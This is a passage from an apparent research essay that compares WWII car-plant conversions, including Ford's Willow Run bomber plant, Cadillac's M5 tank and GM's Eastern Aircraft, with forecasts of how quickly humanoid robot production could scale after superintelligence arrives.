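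The revisionist history weakens accounts in which Detroit changed over almost overnight more than it weakens Alexander's, since his three years roughly agree with Hacker's "several". Hacker also says that governments can speed up mobilisation with simpler contracts, waived regulations and public money for equipment, much as they do in AI 2027. But he thinks studies and trial orders made before the crisis save the most time, and a conversion that began only when superintelligence arrived would not have them.

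Wanek, too, still considers conversion a viable option. He suggests that in a modern programme, civilian companies mass-produce simple items themselves and work as subcontractors on complex ones. Under that approach, car plants might make frames, motors and housings for specialist robot makers. This would be a smaller change than turning car plants into robot factories, and fewer companies would have to learn to make a whole new product.

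### The facts in dispute

The next few years should help to settle whether today's robot bodies are good enough. Cotra would like to see a graph of improvements in robotic hands beside one of humanoid production, and she would lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee will watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in their number, even if the robots were mediocre, would persuade him that he was wrong.

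How fast suppliers can expand is harder to observe in advance, because they have had no reason to try. Epoch AI thinks reducer output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027, a range that includes the 24-fold increase AI 2027 would need. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether the expansion is possible than about whether superintelligence could achieve it in one year instead of three.

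The historical dispute is about how much of the time taken in the 1940s was lost to delays that better planning could have avoided. Alexander's figure of three years comes from a single plant, Willow Run, so how Ford spent those years matters a great deal.

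## How long Ford's Willow Run bomber plant took

Alexander's figure of three years is roughly right for Willow Run. In January 1941, Ford's managers first went to see how the B-24 bomber was made, and Ford delivered its first one in September 1942. The plant reached its promised rate of one aircraft an hour in April 1944, 39 months after that visit. Constructing the building took only a small part of that time. Ford spent most of the rest making tools, remaking them when the aircraft changed, and finding and training people to use them.

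### From an order for parts to a bomber plant

The government first wanted car companies to make bomber parts and aircraft companies to assemble them. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, Knudsen asked car executives for bomber parts at a meeting in New York on 15 October 1940. Ten days later, in Detroit, he set the target at parts for 12,000 bombers and told the companies to use the plants and tools they already had. Planners then settled on 100 "knock-down" B-24 kits a month from Ford. Each kit was a set of finished sections, which Consolidated would join at Fort Worth, Texas, or Douglas Aircraft at Tulsa, Oklahoma. Weber (2001), in *A Historical Perspective*, dates the government's request to December 1940 and puts it at 1,200 bombers, a year's work at 100 kits a month.

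In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, who ran Ford's production, travelled to San Diego with Edsel Ford, the company's president and Henry Ford's son, to watch Consolidated at work. Strategos' *Willow Run*, a web page that reprints Sorensen's account, dates the visit to January 1940, but this must be a mistake because nobody had yet asked Ford for bombers. Sorensen found workers doing the final assembly outdoors on a steel frame. The sun heated and bent the frame, so they had to adjust each aircraft as they went. Parts made to uniform measurements, as Ford's were, wouldn't have fitted.

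Sorensen says he spent that night in his hotel room dividing the B-24 into units and working out the labour and floor space for each. By four in the morning he had sketched a mile-long plant that could finish a bomber every hour. According to Quigley, Consolidated had completed only seven B-24s at about that time. Quigley writes for the Warfare History Network and relies mainly on a talk by Randy Hotton, a former director of the Yankee Air Museum. When Consolidated asked Ford for parts, Sorensen answered that Ford would build complete aircraft or nothing.

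The Army badly needed bombers, but the contracts it signed in February still covered only kits, as Steven Puhl, the plant's retired historian, points out in Kassel Mission's *B-24 Liberator Production Pool 1940-1945*. In the spring, Roosevelt approved a goal of 500 four-engined bombers a month, and planners raised Willow Run's share to 150 kits and 200 complete aircraft. The plant's planned size roughly tripled within weeks of the start of construction.

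Ford built Willow Run on farmland that Henry Ford owned, west of Detroit. The Henry Ford museum's online exhibit, *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, dates the start of construction to March 1941, while Weber and Quigley give April. According to Weber, contractors put up the main assembly building in five months. They sealed off finished sections with plywood partitions so that parts of the plant could start production in September 1941 while construction continued on the rest. The formal dedication followed on 22 October. Business Insider dates the first piece of a B-24 to 9 December, two days after Pearl Harbor. The September date may refer to machines starting up and the December one to the first part fit for an aircraft.

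### The date of the first aircraft

Sources date Willow Run's first bomber to May, September or October 1942. According to Business Insider, an aircraft named Bomber Ship 01 took off from the airfield on 15 May. Quigley writes that Ford's first aircraft was due for delivery in May but didn't fly until September. Weber gives 1 October, as does Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator bomber of World War II*, which adds that the aircraft was named "The Spirit of Ypsilanti" after the nearest town.

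September is the best date for the first aircraft Ford built under its contract. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, counts Ford's deliveries from that month, and Puhl's list of building periods also starts then. The October date is that of a christening, which could easily have taken place a few weeks after the first delivery.

The May aircraft was probably a trial assembly, perhaps from parts that Consolidated had made. In 1941 the Air Corps received $11 million for educational orders to Ford, Chrysler and Hudson, and assembling one bomber by hand would have been a sensible use of some of it. Consolidated's new plant at Fort Worth began this way, assembling kits from San Diego because Willow Run's weren't ready, according to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*. Puhl dates the plant's first work to May 1942. That Ford used Consolidated's parts is only an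 inference, however, and counting the May aircraft as the first would cut the time to the first aircraft from 20 months to 16.

Whichever date is right, the first bombers weren't much use in combat, so the 20 months are the time Ford took to produce a training aircraft. Ford began with the B-24E, nearly the same as the model Consolidated was already building. Johnsen (2026), in *The Evolution of Greenhouse Liberators*, calls it "essentially obsolescent" and says the Army Air Forces accepted it for training crews in the United States while Ford learned the work.

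### Counting aircraft and kits

Willow Run's output figures are hard to compare because some include kits and others don't. Most of the figures in the table come from The Henry Ford, but the total for the end of 1943 comes from History of War and the August 1944 figure comes from the official history. The last column gives the most likely reading of each figure.

| Date | Output | What the figure counts |
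|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 56 | Unclear |
| January 1943 | 37 | Complete aircraft and kits |
| February 1943 | 70 | Complete aircraft and kits |
| March 1943 | 96 | Complete aircraft and kits |
| April 1943 | 146 | Complete aircraft and kits |
| By 3 November 1943 | 1,000 in all | Complete aircraft |
| By the end of 1943 | 1,315 in all | Complete aircraft |
| April 1944 | 453 | Complete aircraft and kits |
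| August 1944 | 428 | Complete aircraft |
| By 9 September 1944 | 6,000 in all | Complete aircraft and kits |
| By 28 June 1945 | 8,685 in all | 6,792 complete aircraft and 1,893 kits |

The count that reached 6,000 bombers must include kits. If the 1,000th and 6,000th bombers belonged to the same count, Ford would have averaged about 490 a month between them, more than in its best recorded month. The monthly figures probably include kits too. If all 349 bombers from January to April 1943 had been complete aircraft, Ford would have made fewer than 100 a month from May until the 1,000th in November, well below April's 146. A slump that deep is possible, since the Army was very unhappy with the plant that September, but the museum reports that output climbed steadily through 1943. The official history gives 428 as the peak for B-24s and reports the kits separately, so the 453 for April 1944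 probably includes at least 25 kits.

Published figures for the final total differ only slightly. The Henry Ford and Puhl both give 6,792 complete aircraft and 1,893 kits, which add up to 8,685, and the official history has one aircraft fewer. Quigley's total of 8,865 has two digits swapped, and Sorensen's 8,800 is a round number. Puhl also notes that the 6,792 were "kits" in a sense, because workers moved sets of sections between stations inside Willow Run and assembled them there. This may be why some accounts confuse the number of complete aircraft with the number of kits. Each kit that Ford shipped held about 80% of the parts of a B-24, so counting each as 0.8 of an aircraft would lower the total by only 4%, to about 8,300.

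### What "one an hour" meant

Sorensen's rate of a bomber an hour counted only the hours that the plant worked. Willow Run ran two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week, so his rate came to 18 bombers per working day. A month of 26 working days has 468 working hours, and in April 1944 Ford made 453 bombers in that time, or one every 62 minutes. Over all the hours in the month, including nights and Sundays, it was one every 95 minutes. April 1944 had only 25 days that weren't Sundays, so either the plant worked an extra day or the 26-day figure is a standard month, but the difference is too small to matter.

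Some accounts credit the plant with much more. The Henry Ford's *B-24 Liberator Assembly Line at Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant, circa 1944*, a record of a photograph, gives the output as 650 bombers a month by the end of 1944. That can't be right, because Ford made 2,685 bombers, including kits, from September 1944 until production ended the following June, which is fewer than 300 a month. The museum's own exhibit describes 650 as a planned rate that was no longer needed once the government cut its order. According to Quigley, the Army had run out of places to park the aircraft because it was losing fewer in combat than it had expected.

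### The length of the job from different starting points

The table gives the number of months from six possible starting points to three possible end points. Ford reached the originally planned rate of 100 bombers a month in April 1943.

| Starting point | To first delivery, September 1942 | To 100 a month, April 1943 | To one an hour, April 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's request, December 1940 | 21 | 28 | 40 |
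| Visit to San Diego, January 1941 | 20 | 27 | 39 |
| Contracts, February 1941 | 19 | 26 | 38 |
| Construction, April 1941 | 17 | 24 | 36 |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| End of car production, February 1942 | 7 | 14 | 26 |

Ford delivered its first bomber seven months after it stopped making cars, but that figure understates the time needed, because Ford had already been working on the plant for a year when car production ended. The visit to San Diego is the fairest starting point for comparison with a robot programme that begins with nothing arranged. Counting from that visit, Ford took about 20 months to deliver the first aircraft and another 19 to reach the full rate of one bomber an hour. The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* dates the hourly rate to March 1944, which would make the total 38 months instead of about 39.

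Measuring to one bomber an hour instead of 100 a month adds a full year to the time Willow Run took. Planners raised the target from 100 to 350 a month in 1941, and Sorensen's hourly rate was higher still, at 468 a month. If output grew steadily between April 1943 and April 1944, it passed 350 a month early in 1944. The later dates seem the better comparison for a forecast of a million robots a month, because that forecast is also a very large target chosen in advance.

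Willow Run was slower than the average new aircraft assembly plant of the time, but only after it had built its first aircraft. According to the official history, such plants took an average of 18 months from the start of construction to the first acceptable aircraft and another 13 to full operation, or 31 in all. Willow Run built its first aircraft in 17 or 18 months but needed another 19 to reach an aircraft an hour. Some of the gap arose because bomber plants generally took longer than fighter plants, and some because of the unusual rate that Sorensen had promised.

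Once production began, it grew fast. Output rose from 37 in January 1943 to 453 in April 1944, which gives

doubling time = 15 months × ln 2 ÷ ln(453 ÷ 37) ≈ 4.2 months.

That is a growth rate of about 7.4-fold a year, faster than Epoch AI's figure for all American tank production and slower than the tenfold that Kokotajlo suggested for humanoids. But the rate wasn't steady. Output doubled every month and a half between January and April 1943, then took more than seven months to double over the following year. A new plant's output grows very fast at first because it starts from almost nothing, and growth slows as the plant nears its limit. To keep doubling every four months, Ford would have needed a second Willow Run by August 1944 and two more by December.

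### Drawings, dies and design changes

The worst early problem was that Consolidated had no blueprints Ford could use. It had sketches, drawings and templates, which were enough for skilled mechanics who adjusted parts as they went, but Ford's toolmakers needed exact dimensions for every part. According to Quigley, 200 Ford engineers worked around the clock to redraw the aircraft. By the time they got their 30,000 drawings back to Detroit, 10,000 were out of date, because Consolidated was still changing the design. Tools that Ford designed from the old drawings didn't work. Hotton puts the delay at six months, about a sixth of the 39-month total.

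The changes continued after production had started. Johnsen explains that enemy pilots learned to attack the B-24 head-on, where early versions had few guns, so later versions needed a powered turret in the nose. A workshop that builds by hand can make such a change by fitting a part differently, but Ford had to alter its dies and jigs. The Henry Ford museum describes each modification as expensive and slow. By 1943 critics had nicknamed the plant "Will it Run".

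Senator Harry Truman, whose committee looked for waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943. According to the museum, Ford's excuses did not impress him, but Quigley writes that his committee blamed Consolidated, whose staff could telephone the plant and order changes whenever they liked. The committee recommended a single plant manager with authority over daily decisions, and production then increased.

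The Army also moved changes off the assembly line. *The Production Record*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, describes modification centres where workers adapted finished aircraft to each theatre of war. The first opened in January 1942, and at their peak they employed more than 45,000 people, more than Willow Run did. Willow Run's figures therefore leave out part of the work of making a usable bomber. The Henry Ford's *Bibliography* lists a chapter on "block changes" in Ford's own record of 1943. These are alterations that a factory saves up and makes together at the start of a new batch.

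A superintelligent planner could probably have avoided the obsolete drawings and the telephone calls, but it couldn't have known about head-on attacks before anyone flew the bomber in combat. Robots will also have faults that appear only in use.

Ford's choice of dies involved a similar trade-off. Aircraft makers used soft metal dies, which they thought were gentler on aluminium, but Ford insisted on hard steel. The steel dies were more precise, lasted longer and did not damage the aluminium. But steel takes longer to cut and is harder to alter, so they probably slowed the start of production and raised the eventual rate. Ford's permanent jig for the centre wing section had the same effect. The museum says it cut the work from 250 hours of labour to one, and Hotton says from about 1,500 to six and a half. They must be counting different stages, but in both accounts the labour fell by more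 than 99%.

### Workers, housing and work sent elsewhere

At its peak, Willow Run employed about 42,000 people, many of whom had never worked in this kind of factory. Each B-24 needed more than 300,000 rivets, and Ford trained new riveters in classrooms at the plant. As the armed forces took young men, Ford recruited across the Midwest and South and hired more women, who made up 15% of the workforce in May 1942 and about 35% at the peak.

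The plant's location made recruitment harder. It was 35 miles from Detroit by the museum's figure, with no highway or streetcar line. Buses made about 165 trips a day from the city, enough, at 50 passengers each, for only a fifth of the peak workforce. An expressway opened in September 1942, the month of the first delivery. Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant* dates the government's $20 million scheme for dormitories and family housing to 1943. Until then, workers who could find war work nearer home had good reason to leave, and Ford had to train replacements for those who did.

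Ford had first planned to make parts at its Rouge complex in Dearborn, but General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, objected that they would be damaged on the road. Making everything at Willow Run meant finding many more workers there, so Ford also sent work to places where workers already lived. Ford's record for 1943 includes a chapter on "Decentralization". The American Automobile Industry in World War Two, a website on the companies' war work, reports that Ford's Lincoln car plant made the B-24's engine housings and prepared its engines for installation.

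These measures took time to show results. In September 1943 the Army's Materiel Command, which bought its aircraft, lost faith in Ford's schedule and suggested that the government take over the plant. The War Department refused and pressed Ford harder. In April 1944 Willow Run made 453 bombers.

It is hard to say how much more productive the workers became, because sources disagree on employment. Quigley reports that it peaked in June 1943 and fell to 17,000 by the summer of 1944, while Weber reports that 42,000 people were still at work when the plant reached a bomber an hour. Any fall would also partly reflect work that Ford had moved elsewhere.

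### How much of the time was building

Willow Run was a new plant on farmland, so its 39 months include construction as well as tooling and ramp-up. The Air Corps had concluded in October 1940 that car factories lacked the space and clearance to assemble large aircraft without extensive alteration. Robots are much smaller, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

An existing building would have saved Ford little time. Production began in September 1941, about six months after construction started, and engineers were designing the tools during those months. The first delivery came a year later, and the plant took another 19 months to reach its full rate. A plant in Detroit would also have had workers, houses and roads nearby, which might have shortened the climb to full production by some months.

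Of the 39 months, 27 remain after subtracting six for the building and Hotton's six for the obsolete drawings. The true remainder is probably higher because the two delays overlapped in 1941.

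## How long plants at General Motors, Chrysler and elsewhere at Ford took

Willow Run was a new factory for a very large aircraft, so its 39 months are a poor guide to how long it took to convert an existing car plant. Two such conversions are better precedents for making robots. Cadillac delivered its first tank about eight weeks after its last car, and General Motors flew its first fighter seven months after setting up a division to build aircraft in five of its old plants. But these times run only to the first unit. Where the date of full-rate production is known, the companies took about one and a half to two years to reach it.

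### Trucks and aircraft sections

Army trucks needed the least change. Clark (1942), in *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan*, an article for Harper's Magazine, points out that General Motors had been making them all along, as well as Allison aircraft engines. The main problem with trucks was that the Army had too many models. According to Wanek, bidding rules left over from the First World War made the Army buy from the lowest bidder, so it ended up with trucks from many different makers. In 1940 the War Department let its officers negotiate contracts instead, and they cut the number of manufacturers. Trucks were therefore easy to mass-produce partly because the buying rules had changed more than a year before any car line stopped.

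A car company could also build just one section of another company's aircraft. According to WardsAuto's *Victory Garden Manufacturing Firms Mutate Mushroom as Makers of Munitions*, DeSoto, Chrysler, Hudson and the rubber company Goodyear made parts for the aircraft maker Glenn L. Martin, while Murray, which made car bodies, made parts for Boeing's B-17. Engineers from the car companies toured the aircraft plants, sketching and taking notes. The aircraft makers still assembled the sections, so the car plants had less to learn than Ford did when Sorensen insisted on building whole bombers.

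Some plants switched products twice. Chrysler's Lynch Road plant in Detroit opened in 1928 to build DeSotos and Plymouths. It later made tank transmissions and truck parts until mid-1943, when Chrysler converted it again to make equipment for enriching uranium.

### A tank built around car engines

In July 1941 the Army's Ordnance Department worried that aircraft production would use up the Continental engines that powered its M3 light tank. General Motors suggested using two Cadillac car engines and Cadillac's Hydra-Matic automatic transmission instead, according to History of War's *M5 Light Tank (USA)*. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that a converted M3 ran 500 miles without trouble in a trial that autumn, and that the Army adopted the design as the M5 in February 1942. History of War dates the prototype to the summer of 1942, which must be a mistake, because Cadillac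 was already delivering production tanks by then.

Cadillac received its first order, for 75 tanks, in November 1941. New Cadillac Database, a website on the company's history, says that car production stopped on 5 February 1942 and that the first tank followed 55 days later, which would be 1 April. Military Trader also says that production of the M5 tank began in Detroit in April. *Cadillac Goes to War, 1942-45*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, says that civilian car production ended on 10 February, which would shorten the gap to 50 days.

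Both figures cover only the period when the plant was making neither cars nor tanks. Cadillac took about five months from the first order. The whole project, including the design and the trial, took almost nine months from when the Ordnance Department became worried about engines. That was still very fast. It was possible because the Cadillac V-8 had barely changed since 1936, so the plant had been making the new tank's engine for years, and because the M3 gave the designers a proven tank to adapt. Cadillac still had to learn to handle armour, tracks and a gun, but it already knew how to make the machinery that drove the tank.

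The design also spread quickly. Military Trader reports that Massey Harris, a farm machinery maker, began building M5s in July and that a plant in Southgate, California, followed in August. These dates don't show how quickly output rose. There is no good figure for the production rate Cadillac had planned or for when it reached that rate, so the case supports little beyond the claim that Cadillac built its first M5 quickly.

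Repeating this with robots would mean designing around the precision reducers, which car plants don't make.

### Fighters and torpedo bombers in old car plants

The Eastern Aircraft Division is probably the closest wartime match to what robot forecasters have in mind. General Motors took five car and parts plants that had lost their work and used them to build a completely different product designed by another company.

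General Aviation News (2020) reports that General Motors sought aircraft work once it saw that civilian production would end. The Navy needed more Wildcat fighters and Avenger torpedo bombers than Grumman, which designed both, could build. General Motors founded its Eastern Aircraft Division on 21 January 1942. *From Building Buicks to Bombers During WWII*, on Military.com, says thousands of employees learned about it from the next day's newspaper. History of War's *Eastern Aircraft Division FM-1 Wildcat* adds that the company first planned to make only spare parts. On 18 April, the Navy gave it one contract for 1,800 Wildcats and another for Avengers.

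None of the five plants had made anything like an aircraft. Linden, New Jersey, could assemble 18,832 cars a month in peacetime. Tarrytown and Baltimore made Chevrolet bodies, Bloomfield made 4,000 batteries a day, and Trenton made door handles, window cranks and trim. Trenton had been idle since 12 December 1941, because government limits on scarce metals had ended the use of bright trim on new cars.

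General Motors' own history of the division (1944) is proud in tone but also lists missed schedules and shortages. Linden finished its first Navy-approved assembly on 23 March. Tarrytown finished its first part on 5 May, and Baltimore finished its first, a single nose rib, on 20 June. Bloomfield shipped a set of fighter assemblies, made mostly from bought-in parts, on 4 July. Linden's first Wildcat flew on 31 August, a month ahead of schedule.

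General Motors' aircraft division took seven months to produce its first aircraft, compared with 20 months at Willow Run. In Flight USA's *Aviation Ancestry* (2013) explains that Grumman supplied ten partly assembled Wildcats for the Linden workers to learn on, and that these became the division's first aircraft. The seven months are therefore mostly the time General Motors took to finish aircraft that Grumman had begun.

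The first Avenger took nearly ten months. It flew from Trenton on 11 November 1942 and almost crashed because someone had installed a fuel valve backwards. When the pilot switched to the reserve tank, no fuel came through, and he had to glide back to the airfield. According to the company's account, a car plant would have caught such a mistake during inspection or soon after the car was on the road, but aircraft workers had to get it right before the first flight.

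By the end of 1942 the Navy had accepted 23 Wildcats and three Avengers. The division employed 22,848 people, twice the five plants' peacetime peak, because managers had hired far ahead of the work to have a trained workforce ready for peak production. Neither aircraft had a reliable parts list yet, and toolmakers were working from several conflicting sets of engineering data. In mid-1942 the Trenton workers had been doing "almost everything by hand", and at the end of the year the plants were still using improvised tools and sorting through parts to find ones that fitted. Ford had the same trouble with Consolidated's drawings. General Motors produced its first aircraft sooner than Ford partly because it accepted handwork at first, whereas Ford tooled up for volume production from the start.

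Output rose quickly in 1943. The company wrote that Linden was making 1,400% more Wildcats by December than in January, when it had made only a few. If that means 15 times as many, then

doubling time = 11 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 2.8 months.

Willow Run's output doubled about every 4.2 months during its main rise, though Linden started from a lower base. Linden and Trenton both missed their schedules in October 1943 and met them in December. Production was scheduled to peak in early 1944, about two years after General Motors founded the division.

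That peak also kept changing. The Navy raised the Avenger order by half in December 1942 and again later. In the autumn of 1943 Linden switched to an improved Wildcat without stopping production. The company compared this to changing car models, except that car plants shut down to retool. The Navy took only 1,150 of the 1,800 Wildcats in the original contract before the new version replaced them. Tarrytown had to retool for an Avenger wing with guns in it, and worked seven days a week while Trenton used up its stock of old wings, which was down to three sets when the new ones arrived.

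### What the aircraft plants kept

General Motors kept the buildings at all five plants but had to extend or rearrange most of them. Trenton's final assembly line had 105 stations, too many for a straight line, so engineers bent it into an S through the old hardware plant and later added an extension for 24 more stations. Bloomfield almost doubled in size. Linden and Trenton both needed an airfield across the road.

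Tarrytown's expansion is one of the few cases where the physical work can be timed separately. The aircraft plant needed another 240,000 square feet, and Chevrolet was making Army trucks next door. When the Army needed fewer trucks, Chevrolet workers began dismantling their lines on 23 December 1942, while the last trucks were still coming off them. Builders reinforced the floor and rewired the whole production area. Eastern's first conveyor line there started on 8 April 1943, three and a half months after the dismantling began. The same job in a smaller space at Baltimore took eight weeks. Clearing and refitting a car plant was therefore quick, at least for a division that already knew what it wanted to put there. The other 20 months or so went on tools, parts and people.

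Some car machinery did transfer to aircraft work. Trenton's machines for bending decorative car mouldings could also bend stringers, the long strips that stiffen an aircraft's skin. Other aircraft plants mostly hammered these by hand, which took one to fifty hours of labour. The machines did it in minutes, and engineers found more than 225 bomber parts suited to them. Conveyors and mechanised paint lines also carried over from car production.

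The plants needed new jigs. Baltimore split the assembly of the Avenger's rear section into 385 small operations and used about 222 types of jig. Each operation was then simple enough for a newcomer to learn quickly. Linden used the same method on part of the Wildcat's assembly and cut the labour from 150 hours to 75. Splitting up work in this way was the car engineers' greatest skill, and it seems to have mattered more than any machine they brought with them.

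### New plants for tanks and engines

Charles Kettering, who ran General Motors' research, gave the industry's view in a magazine article during the debate over conversion. "Tanks are different," he wrote, "so the plants must be different." Wanek's case study of tank production shows how far the government agreed.

When Germany attacked in the west in 1940, the Army had 28 tanks ready for combat. The War Department turned first to locomotive makers, who were used to heavy steel, but Knudsen thought they were set up to build a few specialised machines at a time. He proposed a new plant for Chrysler because tanks needed a very different layout from cars and because he was still reluctant to cut car output. The Army signed Chrysler's contract in 1940, and the government paid for the plant, the Detroit Tank Arsenal. Construction began in September 1940, although EBSCO's reference article dates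 the agreement to 1941.

Chrysler's tank plant was complete in April 1941, seven months after construction began. Chrysler finished its first tank before all the walls were up, so that tank took seven months at most. According to Wanek, the plant was fully operational in early 1942, about 17 months after construction began. Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures to start making the M3 medium tank, and it had barely started when the Army replaced the M3 with the M4 Sherman. Keller, Chrysler's president, later said that the plant never had all the tools and equipment its schedules called for.

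Chrysler's new tank arsenal took less time to reach full operation than General Motors' converted aircraft plants did. Armour plate is heavy and hard to machine, but a tank has thicker parts and looser clearances than an aircraft. Chrysler also assembled tanks from components made elsewhere, and the arsenal gradually became mainly a final assembly plant.

National output followed the opening of the new plants. The table includes the locomotive makers' tanks as well as the car companies'.

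| Year | US tank output | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 331 | – |
| 1941 | 4,052 | about 12-fold |
| 1942 | 24,997 | about 6-fold |
| 1943 | 29,497 | up 18% |

Growth in tank output slowed in 1943 mainly because the Army wanted fewer tanks. By then the 16 plants run by car and locomotive companies could have made 7,705 tanks a month, but their output peaked at about 4,000. The War Department closed four of the plants before the end of the year. Supply had limited output a little earlier. In November 1942, by Wanek's count, a shortage of steel tracks delayed more than 10,000 tanks. An estimate of robot output based on the number of assembly plants could likewise be too high if reducers are scarce.

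Aircraft engines took longer. Ford built a new factory beside its older plant at River Rouge to make Pratt & Whitney engines under licence. Clark says that Ford prepared it for production in 1942, and that the first test runs showed how hard it was for car makers to meet the fine tolerances. Ford designed more than 8,000 machine tools for this job. Chrysler's Dodge plant in Chicago, another engine factory, needed over 7,000 machine tools and had only three-quarters of them by late 1943, nearly two years after Pearl Harbor. Companies across the country were competing for the same tools.

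Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, a paper for the Society of Automotive Engineers, explains part of the difficulty by comparing the Allison aircraft engine with Cadillac's car engine. Allison's crankshaft needed 80 machining operations against Cadillac's 62, but its connecting rod needed 93 against 25, and its cylinder block came in 17 pieces where Cadillac's was a single casting. A company that already made car crankshafts needed relatively few extra steps to make aircraft ones, but connecting rods took nearly four times as many steps, many of them on machines it might not own. General Motors saved time on the M5 tank by using the Cadillac engine unchanged.

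### The cases side by side

The table counts months from the starting date in each row. A dash means no good figure is available.

| Plant and product | Building | Start | First unit | Planned rate | Machines reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Army trucks | Existing | Before the ban on cars | Already in production | – | Probably most |
| Cadillac, M5 light tank | Existing | First order, November 1941 | April 1942 (5 months) | – | Those that made engines and transmissions |
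| Eastern Aircraft at Linden, Wildcat fighter | Existing, rearranged | Division founded, January 1942 | August 1942 (7 months) | Early 1944 (about 24 months) | Few |
| Eastern Aircraft at Trenton, Avenger bomber | Existing, extended | Division founded, January 1942 | November 1942 (10 months) | Early 1944 (about 24 months) | Moulding benders and a few others |
| Chrysler, Detroit Tank Arsenal | New | Construction, September 1940 | By April 1941 (7 months) | Early 1942 (about 17 months) | None on site |
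| Ford at River Rouge, aircraft engines | New | 1941 | – | – | Few |
| Chrysler at Chicago, aircraft engines | New | – | – | Later than 1943 | Few |

The time to a first unit depended mostly on how much of the product already existed. Cadillac had the engine, and Linden had ten half-finished Wildcats. Whether the plant was old or new mattered much less. Chrysler started with a bare field and built its first tank in seven months, as long as Linden took to produce its first unit in an existing building.

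The time to reach the planned rate varied more with the product. The tank plant took about 17 months, the small aircraft about 24, and Willow Run's bomber 39. The best estimate of the time saved by using an existing building is about seven months, the difference between Eastern's 24 months and the 31 that the official Air Forces history gives for an average new aircraft plant. Some of that difference probably came from the smaller size of Eastern's aircraft, because plants making fighters started faster than plants making bombers. Eastern also began after Pearl Harbor, when managers no longer had to protect car sales. There are too few cases to separate these effects.

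Alexander's estimate for robots would have been lower if he had started from Eastern instead of Willow Run. Dividing Eastern's 24 months by his factor of three gives eight months, four fewer than his estimate, which favours the forecasters. But the Wildcat was already a working design, and an experienced manufacturer was on hand to teach General Motors how to build it. After 24 months, the division was also still making aircraft at a small fraction of the rate at which its plants had made cars.

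### The share that went to new plants

Wanek's split for October 1941, 62% for new plants and 38% for converted ones, comes from a 1944 study by the War Production Board. Very little work had moved by then. Only 8% of the industry's workers had been on defence production in 1940. In autumn 1941, Time's *Big Three’s Two-Thirds* put defence orders at $1.9 billion for Ford and General Motors together and $400 million for Chrysler. The whole industry held $14 billion of orders by mid-1942, so most of the work came after October 1941.

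The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body founded in August 1940, built factories and leased them to the companies that ran them. It spent $1.53 billion on plants for the War Department, and half of that, $767 million, went on plants for the car makers. In August 1940 the War Department also let aircraft makers order jigs, dies and equipment before their contracts were ready. According to The Army Air Forces in World War II, these tools cost more than the new buildings.

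Wanek credits two new plants, the Detroit Tank Arsenal and one run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, with 35,371 tanks between them. That is three-quarters of the 47,203 tanks the car industry made. All the industry's other plants, including Cadillac's, made fewer than 12,000. But converted plants also made many of the transmissions, engines and other parts in the finished tanks, and by July 1943 more than 22,000 companies in 43 states were working on the car industry's defence contracts. The new plants' share of the hours worked on tanks would therefore be well below three-quarters.

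General Motors made about 13,000 Navy aircraft in its old plants, compared with Ford's 8,685 bombers and kits at Willow Run. Military.com credits General Motors' Eastern Aircraft division with more than 17,000, but that total includes aircraft built by Grumman. Ford produced more aircraft by weight, because a B-24 was several times as heavy as a Wildcat or an Avenger.

These figures probably overstate how much new building the war work required, because Knudsen and the companies planned the first new plants partly to protect car output. Aircraft makers, fearing new competitors, had also lobbied against giving car companies trial orders, and the War Department went along with them until 1940. If the government had been willing to stop car production in 1940, it might have converted more existing plants and built fewer new ones.

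### How much car machinery was reusable

In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the United Automobile Workers union and a former toolmaker, proposed making 500 fighter planes a day with the car industry's idle machines. Under his plan, the companies would design new dies and fixtures for machines they already owned, pool their equipment and workers as though they were one firm, and give labour a say in running it. Reuther had surveyed idle machines through union members in the plants. At a meeting of about 25 toolmakers and engineers in a Detroit high school, he argued that the first planes could fly in six months, while the more cautious people there said it would take at least seven.

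Clark, who sympathised with Reuther, calls the 500 planes a day "ridiculous on the face of it". The United States averaged about 160 aircraft of all kinds a day from July 1940 to July 1945, with every aircraft company in the country at work. But the guess about the first plane was close, as Eastern took seven months, with Grumman's help and no cars to build.

Knudsen told Reuther in March 1941 that only a very small percentage of existing plant could make aircraft engine parts. They disagreed much less about wings and fuselages. In October 1941 Alex Taub, an engineer whom Clark describes as one of Britain's ablest, told a congressional committee that the industry had estimated in December 1940 that 10 or 15% of its facilities were usable. He said that now that car production was being curtailed, the industry freely admitted to 50%, and perhaps 70% in some areas. Wanek reports early estimates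 from 15 to 50%, with the industry's own the lowest.

The simplest explanation is that the companies were protecting their car sales. Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, later testified that they had supplied inaccurate figures early on, and Truman's committee noticed that they changed their minds only after curtailment made car production impossible. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the companies did this deliberately.

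Much of the gap also has an innocent explanation. In 1940 the companies were estimating how much machinery they could spare while still making cars, and a press that stamped fenders on two shifts wasn't available for anything else. By October 1941 the government had cut car output, so the same press counted as free. Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, used this argument against Reuther in a public debate in March 1942. According to the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942), he called the plan "guns and butter" because it left car production running, and denied that it was a conversion plan. He also complained that it never specified the aircraft's size or engine, though the armed forces wanted dozens of types. He said very few of the big presses that formed car bodies would suit wings and fuselages, although some equipment would.

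Both sides were partly right. Trenton's bending machines show that engineers who looked could find uses nobody had listed, and Geschelin describes car plants converting with virtually no new machine tools. Those plants may have had little choice, given the shortage, and doing without new tools often meant more handwork. Even the 50% figure was an estimate of what could be used, so it doesn't establish how much the companies did use or how well the old machines worked on the new parts. Knudsen seems to have been closer to the truth than Reuther about aircraft engines, given how many tools Ford and Chrysler needed.

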